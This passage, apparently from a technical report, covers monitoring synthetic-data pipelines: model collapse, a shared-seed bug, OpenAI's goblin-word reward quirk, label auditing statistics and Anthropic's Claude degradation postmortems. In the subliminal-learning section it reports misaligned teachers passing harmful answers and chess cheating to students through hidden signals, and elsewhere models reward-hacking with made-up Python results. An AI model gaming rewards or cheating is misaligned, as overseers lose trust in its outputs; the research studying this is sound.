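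A quantity that varies continuously, such as the difficulty of the exercises, narrows in a similar way. In the usual toy model, each generation is a normal distribution fitted to n samples from the previous one by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one:

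expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, so after 50 generations it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of the original.

As with the growing error in the first section, comparing each generation with its predecessor would miss this decline. A variance fitted to 100 samples has a standard deviation of about √(2/100), or 14%, which is much larger than a fall of 1%. The variance rises in about 45 of every 100 generations. A developer who averaged the changes would need about 800 generations before a 1% fall was two standard errors from zero, and by then almost no variance would be left. Measuring each generator with more samples doesn't help either, because the 14% changes are real differences between one generator and the next, and each new generator starts from the variance of the last.

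Individual paths also differ greatly from the average. After 50 generations, the median path has 36% of its original variance. About one path in six has less than 13%, and another one in six has more variance than it started with. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single paths matter more than the average, because a developer of large models carries out only one training process.

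The average variance can even hide the collapse completely. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance on any one path still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because the changes multiply. For example, a rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86, or 98%, of the original. The average stays up because a few paths become very wide while nearly all the others shrink.

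Sampling error alone reduces variety slowly when batches are large. Suresh and colleagues found that the spread approaches zero after roughly n generations, where n is the number of examples in each batch, so with 10,000 exercises per batch this would take thousands of rounds. Real pipelines can lose variety much faster because their settings favour common outputs. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that a low sampling temperature removes rare outputs from the generated data, and the next model then trains on what remains.

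### The argument over model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. *Perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse. The later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. So a generator can lose rare cases and gain strange errors at the same time, and a measure of overall variety may not show either.

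Critics objected that few developers throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. Test error rose when each synthetic dataset replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added it to all the earlier data. Their proof for linear regression shows why. Replacing the data adds the same amount of error every round, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates instead, round i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first round, so the total added error never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's.

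Accumulating data didn't preserve all the variety, though. In the same study, an image model trained on accumulating pictures of faces still varied the main features, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories, and its test error gradually rose. Whether that counts as collapse may depend on whether one cares more about rare cases or average error.

Much of the dispute was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Two groups interpreted the same graph differently, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, because one group counted any increase as collapse and the other counted only an increase without end. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic predictions unrealistic for large models but take the loss of rare data seriously.

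Later theory has clarified when models collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if the model satisfies standard statistical assumptions and each round has enough samples. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on each other's output. A model in such a network can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing, as long as its sources are stable. Collapse occurs when its training data traces back to a model with no stable source.

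It is unclear how well accumulation works for real language models over many rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that it only delays collapse, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. Fresh data helps with the leap-year exercises. If people write a tenth of every batch, and 5 in 10,000 of their exercises involve leap years, the expected number moves a tenth of the way back towards five with each batch. The surviving fraction of an old error, a in the first section's loop equation, is then 0.9. The number can still reach zero, but it no longer has to stay there. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to estimate the probability of failure within a set number of rounds, to help choose such quotas in advance.

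### A collapse caused by one line of code

Liu and Han (2026) report a much faster loss of variety in *Break Step*. They fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B, a small language model, on 2,100 of its own texts per generation. After three generations, the share of distinct four-word phrases fell from 0.98 to 0.15. This happened because the script gave vLLM, the program that ran the model, the same *random seed* (a number that determines the sequence of random draws) for every request in every generation.

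With a shared seed, every request gets the same random draws at the same positions in its text, so the model repeatedly picks certain words there, whatever the prompt. Fine-tuning makes those words more likely, and the next generation uses the same draws, so the model picks them even more often. By the third generation, one phrase appeared in nearly every text. The collapse happened only when requests shared a seed and each generation reused it. When Liu and Han changed the shared seed each generation, the score stayed at 0.95, and when they gave each request a separate seed, it stayed above 0.99.

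Testing responses from the original model one at a time could not have found the fault, because each response was a properly random sample. The fault was only in how the responses related to each other, so comparing them would have revealed it before any training. With a shared seed, 6 to 9% of the texts from five of the models began with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% with separate seeds.

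The experiment also showed that counting phrases can miss incoherence. Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models Liu and Han tested became incoherent within three generations, but their phrase scores stayed high because nonsense rarely repeats phrases. The fast collapse didn't occur at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so some pipelines may have the same bug without being harmed by it.

### What to chart, and what each chart misses

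No single measure covers both kinds of failure, so a developer needs several.

| Measure for each batch | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate exercises | Common exercises becoming more common | Paraphrases, and the loss of rare types |
| Share of distinct four-word phrases | Stock wording | Nonsense, and old ideas in new words |
| Spread of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) | A narrower range of subjects | The loss of a small group of exercises |
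| Share of each topic | Shifts between known topics | Changes within a topic, or topics not on the list |
| Filter rejection rate | More faulty output from the generator | Faults the filter doesn't recognise |
| Share of solutions that pass verified tests | Wrong solutions | Exercises that are correct but easy or alike |

Counting duplicates can reveal lost variety because even one batch contains so many pairs. If the generator writes exercise i with probability p_i, two random exercises match with probability Σp_i². A batch of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs, so if 50 of them match, that probability is about one in a million. The generator is then as varied as one that picks evenly from a million exercises. If the count rises to 100, the equivalent number of exercises has halved to 500,000. Chance would move a count of 50 by only about seven, so the change is obvious in one batch.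 But the sum depends almost entirely on the most common exercises, so rare ones, such as leap-year exercises, could disappear without noticeably affecting it.

The developer has to count duplicates before the filter removes them, and in batches of equal size. The share of distinct phrases also depends on batch size, because a larger batch gives every phrase more chances to recur. Liu and Han therefore always used the first 800 texts.

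Topic shares are the natural way to look for lost rare cases, but an ordinary control chart can't detect the loss of a rare topic from single batches. If a topic averages five exercises per batch, its standard deviation is about 2.2, so the lower three-standard-deviation limit is below zero and even the topic's complete disappearance would not set off an alarm. Combining ten batches raises the average to 50 and the lower limit to about 29, so the chart can detect the loss, but this takes ten times as long.

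Counting the missing topics is faster. Suppose the developer tracks 200 rare topics that average five exercises each. In a healthy batch, each topic has a 0.7% (e⁻⁵) chance of being absent, so one or two will be missing. If the generator becomes half as likely to write about each topic, the expected number missing rises to 16. The total number of exercises on those topics would fall from 1,000 to 500, which is even more obvious, but it would barely change if only a few topics had disappeared.

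Xie and Hu also recommend watching accuracy on rare subjects, which tends to decline early. That requires a control set with enough rare items. All these charts should use the original human-written data, or the first healthy batch, as their baseline.

### Where the goblins came from

The measures in the table are meant to detect a loss of variety or an increase in errors. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins too often, which is neither.

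In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began to investigate its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

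The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company split the mentions by the personality that users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times the rate in all other responses.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

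The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of the creatures became more common there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. This was the feedback loop mentioned in the first section. The same search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were justified.

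OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other animals unless clearly relevant.

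A control chart of the word "goblin" would have shown the rise easily, but nobody knew to count that word. Suppose one response in 10,000 had mentioned goblins before the launch. A daily sample of a million responses would contain about 100 such mentions, with a standard deviation of about 10. A rise of 175% would bring the count to 275, more than 17 standard deviations higher.

A team could count every word. With 50,000 words, an upper limit of three standard deviations would raise about 68 false alarms a day. A limit of five would raise hardly any among reasonably common words, and the rise in "goblin" would still stand out. But each new model uses thousands of words more or less often than the last, mostly for harmless reasons, and someone has to decide which changes matter. OpenAI counted uses of "goblin" in November and thought little of the result. Splitting the counts by personality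 pointed to the cause, so word counts are more useful if the team keeps them separately for each setting and each reward.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic data can also pass on traits that aren't visible in the text. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything other than numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no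 such effect.

A more worrying experiment used a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. This *teacher* solved school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that had the right answer and that another model judged harmless. The *student* trained on them gave harmful answers to about 8% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, compared with below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Tracking the correctness of the training data would not have revealed the problem, because every solution kept had the right answer.

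The filter rejection rate would have given a warning. The filter removed 56% of the harmful teacher's solutions, compared with 12% and 23% for two well-behaved teachers. A team that looks only at the filtered data misses this evidence. But the rate won't reveal every trait. When teachers with a favourite animal wrote computer code, a word search removed at most 5.4% of it, and the model used to detect subtler references removed less than 1%.

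The effect is easier to explain when the student and the teacher start from the same weights. If training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, its outputs on any set of prompts change by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to the weights. When the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is positive unless JΔ is zero. So unless the teacher's outputs on those prompts didn't change, the student moves at least partly towards the teacher, trait included, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but their proof covers only one small step and doesn't show how strong the effect will be after full training.

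The strength of the effect varies widely. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, the lower-compute form of fine-tuning mentioned in the previous section. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one, close to its original rate of 9%.

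*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer when all the weights were trained, so LoRA isn't essential. It also found transfer between models with different starting weights, which earlier work had suggested was impossible, but the effect was far weaker. When a small Pythia model taught a copy of itself, 97% of students showed the teacher's preference more strongly than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point. Using a generator from a different model family therefore reduces the risk without removing it.

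Some of the hidden signal may be simple enough to chart. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training data with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Where number frequencies carry the trait, comparing them with those from a healthy copy of the teacher could reveal that the teacher had changed, but not what the student would learn.

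More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned from the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. Other students learned from number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess, and they tried to cheat in 58% of games, against 11% for the original model. The chess students had access to the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens, which contain more information than the text. In another test, text alone was not enough for the student to learn an arbitrary mathematical function.

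A developer can check for the trait by testing the student, but the result depends on when the test is run and which model the student is compared with. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked students throughout fine-tuning and found that a preference could rise sharply and then fall, so a test at the end may miss it. Data from a teacher without any special preference also shifted the students' choices. A developer therefore needs a control student trained on such data. A developer who instead compares the student with the model before fine-tuning could mistake an ordinary effect of fine-tuning for the teacher's influence.

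A test also requires some idea of what to test for, which is the goblin problem again. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement. It has one teacher model write datasets for several unrelated tasks, fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each, and records how the weights change. The skills differ from task to task, but a trait of the teacher should push the weights in much the same direction every time. The method finds the direction in which the changes are most consistent, then exaggerates it. Student models began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to questions like "What is the capital of France?", so a reader could identify the trait without having guessed it beforehand. Removing the direction instead suppressed the preference and left performance on the tasks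 almost intact.

The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one seven-billion-parameter model, and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task. A trait that appears only under certain conditions, like the French answers, might not leave a consistent enough mark for the method to find.

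## Watching automated labels

The measures in the previous section examine the text of the training examples. Most pipelines also label that text, and a wrong label can ruin an otherwise good example. Suppose a model, the *labeller*, marks 100,000 programming solutions a week as sound or flawed, and only those marked sound go into training. The labeller's accuracy is the share of its labels that a careful expert would agree with, and the developer can only estimate it.

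### Seeding, auditing and repeating

One way is to mix in solutions whose correct labels are already known and count how many the labeller gets right. Experts label these seeded items once, and after that each check costs only a few machine calls. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which is about human labellers, gives two conditions for choosing them. The answers must be certain, and the items must have the same format and distribution as the real work. (They also stop working if the labeller can recognise them, a problem for a later section.)

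*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests keeping a set of 50 to 100 items that nobody edits. That is enough to notice a broken prompt, but it gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. With 100 items and 95% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points.

Known answers are also sometimes wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automated rewards, cites errors in 11% of the reference solutions for HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems. If 11% of the known answers used to test a labeller were wrong, a perfect labeller would score 89%.

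Seeded items show how well the labeller does on old material. To check how well it does on new material, people have to re-label a random sample of its output every week. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate each day what share of views went to content that breaks its rules. Machine labels cost the company about 95% less than human ones. At that ratio, auditing 100 of the 100,000 solutions adds 2% to the labelling bill, and auditing 1,000 adds 20%.

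The auditors must not see the machine's label before they choose their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes to quotations from community discussions, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. The suggestions didn't save time, but people who saw them tended to adopt them, and the model then scored significantly better against those people's labels.

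Auditors also make mistakes, which usually make the labeller look less accurate than it is. If the labeller is right 95% of the time, the auditor is right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on only 92.3% of solutions. A majority vote of three auditors reduces this problem but takes three times as many reviews. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports that three reviewers were 3.6 points more accurate than one in a test on adult content.

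The simplest check is to have the labeller process some items twice. If its two answers differ on 4% of items, at least one answer in each differing pair must be wrong, so at least 2% of its labels are wrong. The check gives no upper limit on the error rate, because a labeller that makes the same mistake both times gives matching answers. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) had a model rate documents on three scales in five separate runs. The runs agreed almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99, but the paper warns that this agreement does not show whether the ratings were right. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) had five models label lyrics repeatedly and found that each model agreed with itself more closely than with the others.

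Labelling the same items again still helps detect changes in the labeller's randomness, such as a higher sampling temperature. When its daily estimate jumps, Pinterest also re-labels the same items before accepting the change as real.

### Correcting the machine's average with a human sample

Suppose the developer wants to know what share of the week's solutions are really sound. The labeller's own figure is precise, because it averages 100,000 labels, but it is biased if the labeller is too lenient or too strict. The audit is unbiased but small. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced, combines the two. For a mean, the formula is

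estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃_j) − (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i).

The first sum runs over the N solutions that only the machine has labelled, and f is the machine's label, 1 for sound and 0 for flawed. The second sum runs over the n audited solutions, where y is the human label. The second term estimates the machine's bias, and the formula subtracts it.

Say the labeller marks 70% of the solutions as sound. Auditors re-label 400 at random. They reject 20 that the labeller accepted and accept 8 that it rejected. The labeller's bias is (20 − 8)/400, or 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 67%. Its 95% confidence interval is

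estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²_(f−y)/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_(f−y) is the variance of the differences between machine and human labels and σ²_f is the variance of the machine labels. Here that gives ±2.6 points. The 400 human labels alone would have given ±4.6, and matching the narrower interval without the machine would have taken about 1,260 of them.

The gain shrinks as the machine labeller gets worse. With an even mix of sound and flawed solutions, the gain disappears once about a quarter of the machine's labels are wrong, and beyond that the correction adds more noise than it removes. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying every machine label by a weight λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the machine's labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ makes its variance no larger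 than that of the human sample alone.

The basic method assumes that the audited solutions come from the same distribution as the rest, so last month's audit can't safely be used to correct this week's labels. It also corrects only the average and leaves the individual labels as they are. In the example, auditors disagreed with 28 of 400 labels, so about 7,000 of the 100,000 are probably wrong, and they go into training unless someone finds them.

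### A weekly chart of label accuracy

Suppose the labeller is 95% accurate when it works properly, and people audit 100 random labels a week. Each audit draws new solutions, so the binomial formula applies, and the standard deviation of the weekly accuracy is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or 2.2 percentage points. The lower limit is three standard deviations below the mean, at about 88.5%. An audit therefore triggers an alarm only if it finds at least 12 errors, which happens in about one week in 234 when the labeller is working properly.

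If accuracy falls to 92%, an audit finds eight errors on average, and it finds the 12 or more needed to trigger an alarm in only about one week in ten. The labeller makes 3,000 more mistakes a week than before, so on average roughly 30,000 extra wrong labels get through before an alarm.

The developer could audit more labels. With 475 a week, the limit rises to 92% and the chart raises an alarm in about half of the weeks after the fall, but the audit takes nearly five times as much work.

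A CUSUM detects the fall sooner without extra auditing. With an allowance of six errors a week and an alarm threshold of 11 errors, it takes about six weeks on average and raises fewer false alarms than the weekly limit. About 18,000 extra wrong labels get through instead of 30,000.

Stratifying, which means auditing and charting each type of item separately, helps even more if the fault is confined to one type. Suppose there are ten equally common types of exercise and all the extra errors are in one of them, so accuracy on that type has dropped from 95% to 65%. The developer audits ten labels of each type, still 100 in total, and investigates when any type has four or more errors. This happens in about half of the weeks after the drop, so the average delay is two weeks, with about 6,000 extra wrong labels. The rule also raises a false alarm about every 98 weeks. If accuracy instead fell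 to 92% on every type, the rule would take about 18 weeks to detect the drop, so it is worth keeping the CUSUM on the total as well.

Li found a similar contrast in an experiment that added artificial drift to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when an expensive judge checked 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic could detect it on the same budget.

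The audit can also concentrate on items that are likely to be a problem. Pinterest selects items for labelling with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, then divides each item's contribution to the average by that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. In three policy areas, this sampling method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Giving the risk score too much weight can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the unmodified score, because a few items with very low selection probabilities dominated the average.

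### When accuracy holds steady but the errors move

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy can miss a harmful change, because accuracy weights all errors equally. Suppose 80,000 of the week's solutions are sound and 20,000 are flawed, and the labeller becomes more lenient.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions marked flawed | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Flawed solutions marked sound | 1,000 | 4,000 |
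| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Flawed share of the solutions marked sound | 1.3% | 4.8% |

Accuracy is the same, but the training data now contains four times as many flawed solutions. The share that the labeller marks as sound rises from 77% to 83%, which is a hint, but a better generator could have caused the same rise. The developer can find out which happened by auditing the accepted solutions separately. A sample of 500 would contain six or seven flawed ones before the change and about 24 after it.

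Models with similar accuracy often make different kinds of errors. On Pinterest's adult-content test, one configuration of GPT-5 was 5.8 points less accurate than a single human reviewer, and one of Gemini 2.5 Flash was 6.7 points less accurate. A team that replaced one with the other would see accuracy change by only about a point. But Gemini's false-positive rate, the share of acceptable content it wrongly flagged, was about 40 points higher than GPT-5's, and the share of violating content that GPT-5 missed was about 28 points higher than Gemini's.

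Accuracy is even less informative when one class is rare. Suppose the labeller also flags malicious code, which appears in one solution in 1,000. If it finds every case but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless solutions, half of its flags are wrong, although its accuracy is 99.9%. If the false-positive rate then doubles to 0.2%, the number of flags rises by half, as if malicious code had become more common. Dobi and colleagues use the relation

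flagged share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ),

where θ is the true share, r is the fraction of true cases the labeller finds and f is its false-positive rate. Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*,

θ = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

Pinterest applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the flagged share. Below that, the company considers the uncorrected figure good enough, as long as its audits show no worrying bias.

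The effect of label errors on a trained model depends on their pattern as well as their number. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a small model that picks one of several options, such as which department should handle a ticket. With clean labels, it was right on 86.9% of test items. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing the same share with the option the model was most likely to confuse with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but the model learns consistent mistakes as a rule. These are single runs, and Khan and Misri didn't test whether the larger drop came from the errors being consistent or from the options being easy to confuse.

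The damage can also fall mainly on rare classes. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), the labelling models did poorly on these classes, and so did the classifiers trained on their labels.

When the labels serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, wrongly accepting bad answers tends to be worse than wrongly rejecting good ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code in which both kinds of error weakened the reward signal equally. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards, 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference in arithmetic experiments. When the reward rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using the format and eventually did about as well as with correct rewards. When it accepted any answer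 that contained the word "python", they learned to write Python-like code with made-up results, and their true score fell almost to zero. The error rate at the start of training did not predict this fall, because few answers contained the word until the reward encouraged it.

### A fixed judge and changing cases

A labeller can also lose accuracy without changing, because the cases it receives have changed. (The next section covers judges whose own version changes.) Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested this on conversations between customers and a shopping chatbot. Judges scored 500 conversation turns, one after another, from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. The researchers measured the mean absolute difference between each judge's scores and the average of three human scores.

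The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. A program could rewrite the judge's prompt after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using the human scores up to that point. The mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. The judge's model and prompt stayed the same from item 164 to item 265, so any change in its error over those items came from the cases. The table gives median errors for some of the prompt-rewriting methods on two of the three kinds of stream.

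| Judge and method | Stream | Items 164–214 | Items 215–265 | Items 266–417 | Items 418–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new scoring rubrics | Low–First | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new scoring rubrics | Split | 0.36 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new instructions and examples | Low–First | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4, new rules and examples | Low–First | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

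The error rose in every row when the cases changed, and in the worst row it tripled. But the new cases on the Low–First streams weren't harder in themselves, since the reported figures imply that the error of the original GPT prompt, which nobody had tuned, fell from about 0.85 to about 0.62. The tuned prompts had probably become too specialised in the earlier cases. On the third kind of stream, called Easy, the original prompt's error rose from about 0.5 to 0.75, so an untuned judge can also become less accurate.

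In the Split row, the error rose further after the first rewrite that followed the change. The program wrote the new prompt from items 164 to 265, half of which came from before the change, and tested candidates on items 96 to 163, which all came from before it, so it may have chosen a prompt that suited the old cases. By the last period, all the methods Kleinkop and colleagues tested on the changed streams again did better than the original prompt, though most had not regained their full advantage.

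Rewriting the prompt whenever the mean error over the latest 20 items reached 0.4 worked better than rewriting it on a fixed schedule. Over the whole Low–First stream, it reduced the error from 0.53 to 0.47 for one method and from 0.59 to 0.49 for another. This approach required an immediate human score for every item, which few teams could provide. The study also used only one dataset and three repetitions per condition.

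Seeded items from the old mix would not have revealed this drift, because the same judge would have kept giving them about the same scores. Only human labels on new cases could have revealed it. Tian and colleagues describe two tests that Pinterest runs for this reason. It re-runs a fixed version of its expert-labelled set to catch technical faults, and it checks the labeller on newly added items to catch changes in the content.

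### When the known answers are out of date

Experts sometimes change their own standard. Suppose the developer's reviewers decide that a solution without error handling no longer counts as sound, which reverses the correct label for 30 of 400 seeded items. A labeller that follows the new rule perfectly now scores 92.5% against the old answers, while one that still follows the old rule scores 100%. The chart would therefore raise an alarm if the developer correctly updated the labeller, but not if the labeller were left unchanged.

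Facts go out of date in the same way. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared the stored answers in five question sets with current information and measured how often models lost marks for up-to-date answers.

After a policy change, Pinterest's experts re-label the existing set under the new rules. Comparing the old and new labels shows which kinds of content the change affects. The company then scores its reviewers and models only against the new labels. The old version is still worth keeping, because overwriting it would make earlier results impossible to compare with later ones. The developer can score the current labeller once against both versions and use the score on the new one as the new baseline.

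Reviewers can gradually become stricter without anyone noticing. When they do, the labeller's accuracy falls in the weekly audit but stays level on the seeded items. The same thing happens when the cases change. To tell the two apart, the developer can give reviewers some solutions that they labelled months ago, without the old labels. If they now reject many that they used to accept, their standard has become stricter. If they mostly repeat their old labels, the new cases are the more likely cause. Researchers rarely report this kind of check. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported whether the same annotator gave the same answer twice.

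## Telling a worse model from a changed evaluator

A lower evaluation score can mean that the model got worse or that the evaluator changed. A team can only ask which happened if its evaluation shows a decline. Anthropic has published accounts of two periods when Claude's answers got worse, and both times users noticed the decline before the company's evaluations showed it.

### Six changes that made Claude worse

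Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. In its April 2026 report on the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Cause | Dates | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to servers set up for much longer prompts | 5 August to 4 September 2025; fix complete by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
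| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | From 25 August 2025; rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less capable answers |
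| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users repeatedly got worse answers while most noticed nothing. According to its status page *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks after the bug began. Anthropic has not said what share of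 traffic the 2026 changes affected.

A fault that affects a small share of requests barely changes the average score. Suppose a coding task passes 80% of the time on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of tasks go to the wrong server, the overall pass rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. Even if 16% do, it falls by only 3.2 points.

Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final result can miss the degradation. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load balancing. The company now runs evaluations continuously on its production systems, because a test that bypasses the router cannot detect a routing fault.

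The stray characters would have been much easier to detect than a lower pass rate. Suppose one English response in a million normally contains a Thai character, and a fault raises this to one in 10,000. A program that scans 100,000 responses would then find ten on average, instead of 0.1. Anthropic has since added such a test to its deployment process. As with the goblins, though, someone has to know which symptom to count.

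The three changes of 2026 reached users for different reasons. Anthropic's tests showed slightly lower intelligence at the reduced reasoning effort, but the company judged the gain in speed worth it, and users disagreed. The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which few tests simulate. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

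The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Running the original tests more often might not have helped, because they may have contained no tasks that the instruction made harder.

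### How many task runs a three-point drop takes

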